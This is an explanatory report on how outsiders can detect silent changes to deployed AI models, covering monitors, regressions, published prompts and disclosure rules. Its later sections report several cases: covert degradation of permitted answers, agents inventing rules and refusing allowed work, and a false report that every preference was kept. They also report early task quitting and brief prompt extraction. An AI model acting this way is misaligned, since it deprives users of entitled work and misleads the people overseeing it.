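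| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two scores overlap, so the main advantage of log-probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower price. Many of the changes were tiny, such as a single step of fine-tuning, so the low score for Model Equality Testing doesn't contradict its better results on larger changes. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and commercial models may be noisier.

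Monitors can be too expensive to keep running. DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Their own monitor checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, including 34 in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Nobody has confirmed how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. When the researchers asked several companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 looks harmless, because the displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The method can't distinguish a fault from an improvement, or new weights from new server software.

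Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, which rules out one-token checks. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show exactly which model produced an answer, but the company has to cooperate, and one method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

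### Why chat apps are harder to test

All these tests rely on keeping the input fixed, which users can't do in a chat app. The system prompt may include the date, and saved memories and routing can change between messages. Users usually can't set the temperature or see log-probabilities, and they have no reference copy of the model for comparison.

| Test | What it needs | What a chat app changes or hides |
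|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Reference weights or earlier answers, with the same prompts and sampling settings | The full prompt, the settings and sometimes the model |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities and an unchanged prompt | Log-probabilities and the system prompt |
| Repeated benchmark | Questions with checkable answers, and many runs | Memories, routing and experiments that affect only some accounts |

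High sensitivity is a drawback when testing a chat app, because a monitor that can detect one step of fine-tuning may also be triggered by a new date in the system prompt. A tester can turn off memory, open a new chat for each question and count correct answers. This could reveal a large drop in quality, but not whether the weights, the prompt or the router caused it.

### Daily trackers of coding agents

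Public trackers of coding agents accept this limit and test the whole product. The best-known one, from MarginLab, runs Claude Code every day on tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software problems. It always uses the latest Claude Code release and Anthropic's current top model. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* reports that MarginLab started the project in response to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem and has no ties to the companies whose models it tests.

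Marginlab's tracker runs only 50 tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists how far the pass rate must move before the tracker treats the change as statistically significant.

| Tasks | Period at 50 a day | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One day | ±13.8% |
| 350 | One week | ±4.8% |
| 1,400 | Four weeks | ±2.3% |

In late January 2026 the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. In the thread on frontpage, a co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five to ten times a day, and noted that overloaded servers alone could move the score. Another commenter replied that a tracker should catch that kind of decline, which seems right from a customer's point of view. Others asked why the chart began on 8 January, since an unusually good starting period would make ordinary results look like a decline. At the 5% standard,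 30 daily results would include one or two false alarms even if nothing had changed.

The January drop came too early to have been caused by any of the three changes to Claude Code that Anthropic confirmed that spring, so it doesn't establish that a tracker found a fault before Anthropic did. Two of those changes would also have been hard to detect with this design. The word limit lasted four days, or 200 tasks. With that many tasks, only a change of six or seven points would have stood out, and Anthropic measured a drop of 3%. The bug that discarded old reasoning occurred only after a long idle break, which a benchmark run would probably never include. Anthropic itself took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A month of results might have revealed the lower reasoning effort, but Anthropic had announced that change.

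### What OpenAI found in Codex

The complaints about Codex show how hard it is, even with full access, to tell whether a model has changed. They grew around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, so some users may have been reacting to the new model rather than to a later fault. Users also complained about different things. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one person thought the tool had been much better in preview, while another reported that it kept hanging and asked whether there was an outage.

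OpenAI's engineers checked hardware, feature flags and request encoding, and also ran evaluations directly on the production system. They tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 on, the effect of turning on web search, and two months of prompt edits. None of these explained a decline. Version 0.45 performed as well as earlier versions and used about 10% fewer tokens.

They did find problems in how Codex worked. In long sessions, Codex could summarize its own summaries. When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and tried to recreate it, which could cause problems if interrupted. Users said tasks took longer, although the servers had become faster to respond. In some of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex, and OpenAI's evaluations favored simpler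 setups.

Tibo doesn't estimate how much each of these contributed to the complaints, or how many complaints remained unexplained. OpenAI set up a permanent team to monitor Codex's performance in real use.

The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, traces it to a security change in a version released on 1 October. The change altered environment variables, which are settings that tell a program things like where to find the software it needs. Programs that Codex started could therefore run with different settings from the user's own. Fitch writes that these programs fell back to something else without an obvious error, and that this happened only in release builds on computers set up in certain ways.

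That could explain why OpenAI's tests of successive versions missed the fault, if the test machines weren't set up that way. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the faulty version came out, and included measurements and steps to reproduce the fault. The complaints had begun before that version existed, so this fault can't account for the earliest ones. Fitch could trace it because the code for Codex's command-line program is public, unlike the weights, the servers or the router.

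## Whether frequent small updates are safer than rare large ones

A developer that updates its model often can make each change smaller, but it also has more chances to break something. The arguments for frequent updates come from AI companies, which want to learn from real use, and from software engineering, where small changes are easier to test, trace and reverse.

### Learning from real use

OpenAI releases AI systems in steps and learns from each one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In 2023 it argued that society needs time to adjust to increasingly capable AI, and that people can discuss the technology better once they have used it. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in 2025, argues that if AI improves gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI says it previously expected a sudden leap, which led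 it to hold back GPT-2 at first.

The company admits that lessons from one model may not apply to the next. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for general release, and says it might limit those to trusted users.

This argument is mainly about successive, more capable models, so it only indirectly supports frequent updates to a deployed model. If people need time to adjust, that is also a reason not to change a popular chatbot overnight without notice.

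According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the 2025 post subtly favors releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Few regressions would meet that standard before release. Before the GPT-4o update, testers' doubts were officially recorded as a feeling that the model was slightly off.

After that update, OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. That's true, but users find those problems by being exposed to them.

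### What surveys of software teams show

If a release contains one change and something breaks, engineers know which change to examine and can undo it without losing other work. If it contains eight changes, the fault could be in any one of them or in an interaction between any of the 28 pairs.

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that surveys software teams. Gene Kim, who worked on its 2013 research, recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that many companies then dared to release only once a year. The research suggested that reliability required smaller and far more frequent releases. But teams that did this also needed automated tests, close monitoring, and systems whose parts they could change independently. Good management may explain both the frequent releases and the reliability, so the link doesn't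 prove that releasing more often makes a team reliable.

DORA measures instability partly by the change fail rate, the share of releases that need immediate repair or reversal. A release that causes a crash usually counts, but one that makes a model slightly more flattering doesn't count until someone notices and acts. DORA's surveys also rely on what people report about their own teams.

AI coding tools provide a rough test of what happens when teams produce more changes. In DORA's 2024 survey, heavier AI use was associated with slower delivery and less stability. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, it was associated with faster delivery but still with less stability, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025). DORA reports these effects in standardized units, which show their direction but not how many more releases failed.

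Google Cloud (2025) explains the result by arguing that more changes lead to instability when a team lacks strong automated tests and fast feedback. DORA's leader, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget (2025) that teams are always under pressure to move faster and that stability "kind of comes second". Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) disputes that good engineering protects a team, reporting that volume rises and quality falls as AI adoption increases. Faros is a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, so its claim needs independent support.

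*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), summarizes a later DORA report that models the change fail rate rising from 5% to 6% with AI adoption. The post also reports that incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%. These two increases could describe the same teams only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half, which would contradict the post's account of rising output, so they probably come from different data.

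None of this isolates release frequency, because AI also changes who writes the code and how well anyone understands it.

### When splitting a release reduces risk

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about:

expected faulty days per year = releases per year × chance that a release is faulty × days until it is fixed

Suppose one large yearly release has a 50% chance of a fault that lasts 20 days, for an expected 10 faulty days. Fifty small releases, each with a 2% chance of a fault that lasts five days, give an expected five faulty days. But if the tighter schedule reduces testing and each release's chance of a fault rises to 5%, the expected total is 12.5 days, more than for the large release.

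Small releases make faults easier to trace only if engineers notice a fault before the next few changes go live. A company that releases weekly and takes three weeks to recognize a fault will have made about three more changes by then. Claude's faults in 2025 overlapped this way.

### Counting the answers that an update breaks

An accuracy score can't show how many correct answers an update broke. If accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, the update may have fixed the answers to 2% of the test items and broken none, or fixed 7% and broken 5%.

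| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 75% | 5% |
| **Old version wrong** | 7% | 13% |

Researchers call the broken items negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, defines the negative flip rate as

NFR = (items the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all items)

The rate in this example is 5%. Some studies divide by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 6.25%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) points out that the NFR can never exceed the new version's error rate, which makes it hard to compare models of different accuracy. So it also divides the flips by the new version's errors. In the example, 28% of the new version's mistakes are ones the old version didn't make.

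*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) measured flips in text classifiers built on BERT, an early language model. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested newer open models with at most nine billion parameters. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) included commercial models but tested only one task, judging how relevant a passage is to a search.

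| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Items broken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, retrained with a new random seed | Four sets of text to classify | −0.3 to +1.0 | 2.3–4.2% | Xie and colleagues |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Choosing a sensible ending | +0.2 | 10.3% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Difficult multiple-choice questions | +2.1 | 12.2% | Sheng and Lu |
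| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Search relevance, two datasets | +1.6 and −0.4 | 2.3% | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | Search relevance, two datasets | −20 and −22 | 28.0% | Yu and colleagues |

The 28.0% must be a share of all judgments, not of GPT-4o mini's correct ones as Yu and colleagues describe it, because accuracy fell too far for their description to be right. The newer model therefore got wrong about half of the judgments that the older one had got right. With a more detailed set of grading questions in the prompt, only 11.5% of judgments went from right to wrong, and accuracy rose.

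Sheng and Lu found that on the multiple-choice questions, the old model had usually been less confident about the correct answers that became wrong than about those that stayed right, so some were probably lucky guesses rather than lost skills. Confidence was much worse at predicting which programming answers would become wrong.

### How small updates add up

The BERT result weakens the case for frequent retraining. Xie and colleagues changed only the random seed, and on average at least 2% of items in every set flipped from right to wrong. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that retraining a classifier from the same starting point on a larger dataset also caused many flips.

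Splitting one update into many can break more answers in total if each retraining breaks some answers no matter how little it improves the model. Suppose a yearly update raises accuracy from 80% to 86% by repairing 11% of items and breaking 5%. Twelve monthly updates that each repair 2.5% and break 2% reach the same accuracy, but they break answers 24 times per 100 items. Some items may break, recover and break again.

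Commercial developers may do better than this by starting each update from the previous version's weights. The Gemini Flash update in the table broke few judgments, although the study can't show how Google trained it. Changes to prompts or server software don't involve retraining, so the BERT figure doesn't apply to them.

Small losses can also escape notice. If a company's tests reliably detect only drops of two points or more, six updates that each lower the score by half a point could all pass and leave the model three points worse. Comparing every version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the total drop.

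The Gemini releases show why the direction of such drift is hard to predict. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Flash within three and a half months. With the simpler of two prompts, agreement with human judges fell between the first and last versions by about one point on one dataset and two points on the other. With the more detailed prompt, agreement was unchanged on one dataset and rose seven points on the other.

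### People who have learned a model's habits

An update does more harm when it breaks answers that people have learned to rely on. Suppose an accountant uses a model to process equal numbers of domestic and foreign invoices. The old version gets every domestic invoice right but only half the foreign ones, so the accountant checks only the foreign ones and corrects the mistakes. A new version gets 90% of the domestic invoices and 80% of the foreign ones right. The model's accuracy has risen from 75% to 85%, but until the accountant changes habits, 5% of the finished invoices contain errors, up from none.

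Echterhoff and colleagues make this argument, citing a 2019 study led by Gagan Bansal on the mental models people form when working with AI. They add that even a change from one wrong answer to another can bother users, who may have found ways to cope with the old mistake. But they tested only models, so their flip rates don't show how much work an update spoils or how quickly users adapt. Frequent updates would make adapting harder, while a single large one requires users to relearn more at once.

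Developers can reduce flips through training or by combining models. Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights to imitate the new model where it predicted the next word correctly and the old model where it did not. For the Llama update, this cut the flip rate by about 40% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. The method worked less well when the old model was much weaker than the new one. Xie and colleagues cut flips by about a third on average by training the new model to match the old one's outputs on examples that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. Combining the votes of five models cut flips by 56% when the old and new models had the same design and by 21% when the new one was larger.

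Keeping a new model close to the old one also preserves the old one's faults, and Echterhoff and colleagues warn that this could pass on biases. This approach might have limited GPT-4o's jump in flattery in April 2025, but it would also have helped preserve the milder flattery already there.

Sheng and Lu tried keeping the old model running and sending it the 10% of requests most likely to break, which they picked using signals that compared the two models. Across three trials, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. The 1.8-point gain amounts to about three of 164 programming problems, and they chose the signals after seeing the results.

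### Size, separability and reversibility

The record doesn't clearly show whether frequent small updates are safer than rare large ones. GPT-4o was updated fairly often, with five major updates in its first year, but the one that failed combined several changes. Small, routine changes made Claude worse, while GPT-5's problems came with a large replacement.

| Change | Size | Could the developer isolate the cause? | Could it reverse the change? |
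|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several training changes at once | Only partly | In about a day, though the older version also flattered |
| Claude's servers, August 2025 | Small changes | Only after weeks, as the faults overlapped | Yes, but some fixes took weeks to reach every platform |
| GPT-5 launch, August 2025 | New models, a new router and the loss of old models | Yes, for the router fault and the missing models | GPT-4o returned within days for paying users |
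| Claude Code's word limit, April 2026 | One instruction | Yes, by testing the prompt line by line | Yes, by deleting the instruction |

Regardless of how often updates ship, it matters how large they are, whether their changes can be separated from one another, and whether they can be reversed. The number of lines changed is a poor guide to an update's size, as the edits to Grok's prompt showed. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

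Releasing changes separately, with enough time between them for faults to appear, would make the causes of those faults easier to find. But allowing a month for each of three changes would take three months, and users would wait longer for any improvements. Waiting also prolongs faults that a model already has, such as the flattery that remained in GPT-4o after the rollback. A sensible policy would therefore allow quick repairs while leaving more time between optional changes.

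In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its experience with a long-running model had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. That model was in limited internal use, so the episode supports cautious trials more than frequent updates to a public product. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to deployed models, because that update would have reached ChatGPT's users.

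No published study seems to compare how often AI companies update their models with how often those updates cause harm. Flip rates for the updates that OpenAI and Anthropic make without changing the product name also seem to be unpublished. A company could collect better evidence by giving one group of users its changes monthly and another group the same changes quarterly, then comparing how many answers broke, how long users were exposed to them, and how much work people had to redo.

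## Published system prompts, changelogs and fixed model versions

Outsiders could judge an update far more easily if they knew when it happened and what it changed. A company can publish its system prompts, keep a changelog, and let customers stay on a fixed model version.

### What a published prompt reveals

After Grok made unprompted comments about South Africa in May 2025, xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub, which keeps a history of edits. *Make The Prompt Public*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that every company should do the same. If prompts were public, an employee or owner couldn't secretly use them to bias a chatbot's answers.

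The post's other example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 added black and brown people to pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers. AI Futures Project traces this to a prompt line that asked for a mix of genders and ethnicities in every picture of people. The next instruction was not to reveal the guidelines. Anyone who had read the line about genders and ethnicities beforehand could have predicted the result.

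A company with a long-term plan to sway its users could train the bias into the model's weights instead of putting it in the system prompt. AI Futures Project therefore also wants companies to publish specs like OpenAI's Model Spec. A public spec gives users a standard to hold the company to, but it doesn't make the model comply, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

A company could publish one prompt and use another. AI Futures Project argues that regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, and that legal protection for whistleblowers would help expose such lies. This is fairly convincing about deliberate fraud, but xAI's published record was incomplete in July 2025 without any proven lie. Willison pointed out in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler did not appear in its published history. He had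 first suspected two lines in the public file. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each one automatically when it went live.

Publishing system prompts can also help customers correct a model's behavior. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, it found that some responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm had got worse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), edits to the Claude website's system prompt largely corrected this while the company worked on a fix in training. Software that calls the model through the API doesn't receive that prompt, so a company building a counseling app would have had to notice the weakness and write its own instructions, or copy Anthropic's.

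### What the archives leave out

A published prompt is often a template. Grok's has a line about web search that appears only when search is on, and others that appear only when memory is on. Two such switches allow four different prompts, and ten would allow 1,024, so a reader of the file can't tell which prompt produced a particular reply.

The Claude prompts that Anthropic publishes also omit some tool descriptions, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. These descriptions explain when and how to use each tool, so a bad edit to one could change Claude's answers without changing the published prompt. AI Futures Project mentions a suggestion that Grok's South Africa instruction came through a tool, in which case publishing the main prompt would not have exposed it.

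Anthropic's archive covers the Claude website and mobile apps, so it doesn't include the prompt with the word limit that hurt Claude Code in April 2026. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so a skilled user can intercept its instructions, as Willison did in October 2025, but most people never will.

Even developers who write their own system prompt may not know everything the model receives. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer, although he hadn't supplied it. The model still gave the right date after he added his own system prompt, so OpenAI was evidently inserting some text. Another developer extracted what looked like this hidden prompt, which set the default level of detail at 3 out of 10. Willison could not confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate, and he wanted OpenAI to document the hidden prompt.

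### Which companies publish

In a comparison of eight companies in late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their leading systems, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did not. OpenAI does, however, publish the prompts for Codex, and ChatGPT will often recite its instructions. When Willison asked in several ways for the prompt behind ChatGPT's study mode, he got the same text each time. This is decent evidence that the text was real, since an invented prompt would probably vary.

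Anthropic has continued to maintain its archive of system prompts, which has dated entries going back to July 2024. By late 2025 it included three updates each to the prompts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. In April 2026, Willison used it to identify the changes between the Opus 4.6 and 4.7 prompts.

xAI seems to have let its archive lapse. A September 2026 listing of the public code of SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself, shows that the company last updated the Grok prompts on 18 November 2025, though it had updated several other projects that month. Perhaps nobody edited Grok's instructions for ten months, but given their history that's hard to believe. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products, so he had apparently stopped counting xAI.

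Keeping a system prompt private does little to protect it, because a rival can probably extract the text in an afternoon. Companies can still argue that the text is valuable. OpenAI built study mode, which guides students instead of doing their homework, out of custom instructions written with teachers, and a rival could copy those just as quickly if they were published.

People who want to manipulate a model could also search a published prompt for weaknesses or dangerous details. AI Futures Project would let companies redact such passages if they explain why and give the public a reason to trust that explanation. Anthropic has published its chat prompts for more than two years without apparent commercial damage, which makes both objections look weaker.

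### Release notes

Publishing changes to a model's weights would not inform readers the way publishing a prompt does, because nobody could read billions of altered numbers. The company has to describe the change in words, and it can only describe what it knows about the change.

OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April 2025 GPT-4o update and that its release notes had said too little about the changes. It promised to announce future updates "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain their known limitations. Its record since then is mixed. It disclosed GPT-6.2 Astra's incomplete reporting in the system card, but relied on release notes to tell free users about the December 2025 routing change.

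Full release notes in April 2025 would have shown users that the model had changed and when, which they need to know to connect a strange reply with an update. The notes still would not have warned anyone about flattery, because OpenAI had not measured it.

Anthropic's notes have also had gaps. In summer 2025 the company added two major features to its Claude apps and documented them only in short posts on Twitter, so Willison had to experiment to find out how they worked.

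### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, programs that detect risky topics in a request. Requests flagged for cybersecurity or biology went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to still answer requests about building frontier language models, but less well and with no notice to the user.

The company disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The policy was therefore public from the first day, but the company kept each use of it secret.

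Willison (2026) quotes the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. It covered work such as pre-training pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Anthropic could weaken an answer by changing the prompt, applying a small set of extra trained weights, or using steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction.

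Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The rate within those organizations could be much higher. If they produced 0.1% of all traffic, 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. If they were heavy users and produced 1% of all traffic, 3% of their requests would.

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. It explained why its own safeguard was invisible in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. According to Anthropic, people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so making one robust takes time. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, and that it could release one quickly with very few false positives.

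The first part of this makes sense, since someone who sees a refusal can reword the request. The claim about false positives is harder to trust, because a user whose ordinary question set off the classifier would have seen only a mediocre answer and had no reason to report a mistake by a safeguard.

The policy drew fierce criticism. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that a model that gets less intelligent without his being notified is "categorically misaligned", and others feared that researchers could no longer trust their benchmarks of Claude. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still let itself use the model for the research it was hindering elsewhere (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers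 to justify a monopoly.

Anthropic gave in late on Wednesday 10 June, telling Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologizing. From that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for the refusal. The restriction itself remained. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic recorded the reversal in the system card's changelog on 11 June and replaced the original description. This works well for readers of the current card, but older copies and quotations keep circulating. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) reported the hidden limits as if they were still in force.

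### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

That article appeared during a new wave of posts by developers accusing Claude of sabotaging machine-learning work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two of the best-known cases.

A pixel artist who posts as Astropulse compared two image models, one built with Claude's help and one with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The Claude-assisted model still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while the Gemini-assisted one produced clean pictures after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his instructions and built something different from what it described. The comparison is weak evidence of sabotage because it involves only one project, and the two assistants may have chosen different designs.

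The other accuser, Jake Kozloski, runs a matchmaking company called Keeper. He asked Neon a leading question, whether Claude had sabotaged his code, and then published Neon's timeline, which summarized work logs, messages and code history. According to the timeline, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep every preference that members listed about looks unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, helper agents working under Claude had labeled ethnicity a "protected trait" and excluded ethnicity and skin tone by default.

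Two days later, a reviewing agent wrote that a human should decide about skin tone preferences, but the agent fixing the code deleted them. On 19 November, Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was included. Keeper says about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

If the logs are accurate, this was a serious failure, and the false report to the lead may be the worst part. But the logs don't show that Anthropic trained Claude to do this. The same rule also threw out preferences about freckles and other features that Keeper's model didn't track, and there is no obvious ideological motive for excluding those.

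Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied on 28 November that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, he blamed excessive caution. During long tasks, Claude sometimes makes up rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. Anthropic had also seen this in its own work. The explanation fits Keeper's timeline well, in which one agent invented a rule, others enforced it, and a different agent picked it up on a new task a month later.

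The suspicion about machine-learning research is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic had limited its newest models. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and disclosed that it had limited, through training, some abilities that could directly speed up the development of new AI systems. It said this should not interfere with ordinary programming or conventional machine-learning research. Infobae reports that Arbus added that Fable 5.2 should perform close to the earlier Opus 5.5 in language-model research. Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation group METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one.

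This limit can't explain what happened at Keeper, where the work began in October and the faulty code lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author. But it does create a new problem for disclosure, because a limit trained into the weights affects answers without any event, such as a classifier blocking a request, that could trigger a notice.

Users also had reason to find Mythos 5.2 unhelpful because it sometimes quit tasks early. Its system card reports that it stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open-ended research tasks. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. A developer with a half-finished project therefore can't easily tell whether the cause was the trained limit, the model's own rules or this tendency to quit early.

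Arbus asked people to send in their session identifiers so that Anthropic could investigate. Publishing a count of those sessions by cause would be more persuasive than another denial. Sabotage by design seems unlikely in the two cases described, but Anthropic had made the accusation believable in June.

### What a pinned version holds still

Customers can learn about a model change from a changelog and postpone it by using a pinned version. Developers who use an API can often choose between an alias and a dated name. An alias such as "gpt-4o" points to whichever version the company currently prefers, while a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" should keep pointing to the same version. Customers who use a dated name can test a newer version on their own tasks and switch only if the results are good.

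The guarantee covers less than many customers probably assume.

| What could change | Does a pinned version prevent it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if the company honors the name | Google redirected a dated Gemini version in May 2025 |
| Serving stack | No | Claude's three bugs of 2025 |
| Text the company adds to the prompt | Not necessarily | The date that OpenAI supplied to GPT-5 |
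| Safeguards around the model | No | Anthropic replaced Fable 5's hidden limits within days |
| The customer's own prompt and tools | The customer controls these | A badly worded edit by the customer |
| Availability | Only until the company withdraws the version | Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 |

Google's redirect is the clearest case of a company breaking the main promise of fixed model versions. Developers had been using a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under a name that included its date, 25 March 2025. When Google released a new preview on 6 May, it redirected the old name to the new model. Google presented this as a convenience because developers would get the improvements without changing their code. But it defeated the purpose for those who had chosen the dated name to avoid unexpected changes. Google labeled both versions as previews, which usually come with weaker promises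 than finished releases.

Safeguards can also change which model answers. Under the visible system adopted for Fable 5, Anthropic's apps automatically passed a blocked request to an Opus model and told the user. The API did not switch models by default, which is better for software because an unexpected substitute could break a program that depends on one model's behavior. By the release of Fable 5.2, blocked cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to the newer Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

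Providers eventually retire pinned versions. Anthropic's policy has been to give API customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice before it removed the API version of GPT-4o that tracked ChatGPT, while ChatGPT users got 15 days. Governments can cut access with less warning. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored them on 1 July after the government lifted the controls.

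A customer who stays on a pinned version until the provider retires it faces the drawbacks of any large, rare update, often with a deadline added. Pinning works best for a customer who has tests ready and moves to a newer version once it passes them.

### What the law requires

AI disclosure rules mostly cover new models and severe dangers, so they would have revealed few of the regressions of 2025 and 2026 to the public.

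California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring public notice of model changes. Developers of frontier models, defined partly by the very large amount of computing used to train them, must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report must include the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified". A major retraining could qualify, but a one-line prompt edit almost certainly wouldn't. Even when a report is required, the company doesn't have to disclose that its model has become more flattering.

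The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a measure, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, that commits signatories to provide the system prompt and the principles the model should follow as part of a model report. Signatories send the report to the EU's AI Office and have to update it when they have reason to think their assessment of severe risks no longer holds. OpenAI and Google signed the code, so European regulators may see prompts that those companies' users can't.

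A July 2025 US executive order requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and politically neutral. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations to the agency buying the model. The agency could therefore learn about an instruction like the one that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism, but members of the public using the same chatbot would still have to find it themselves.
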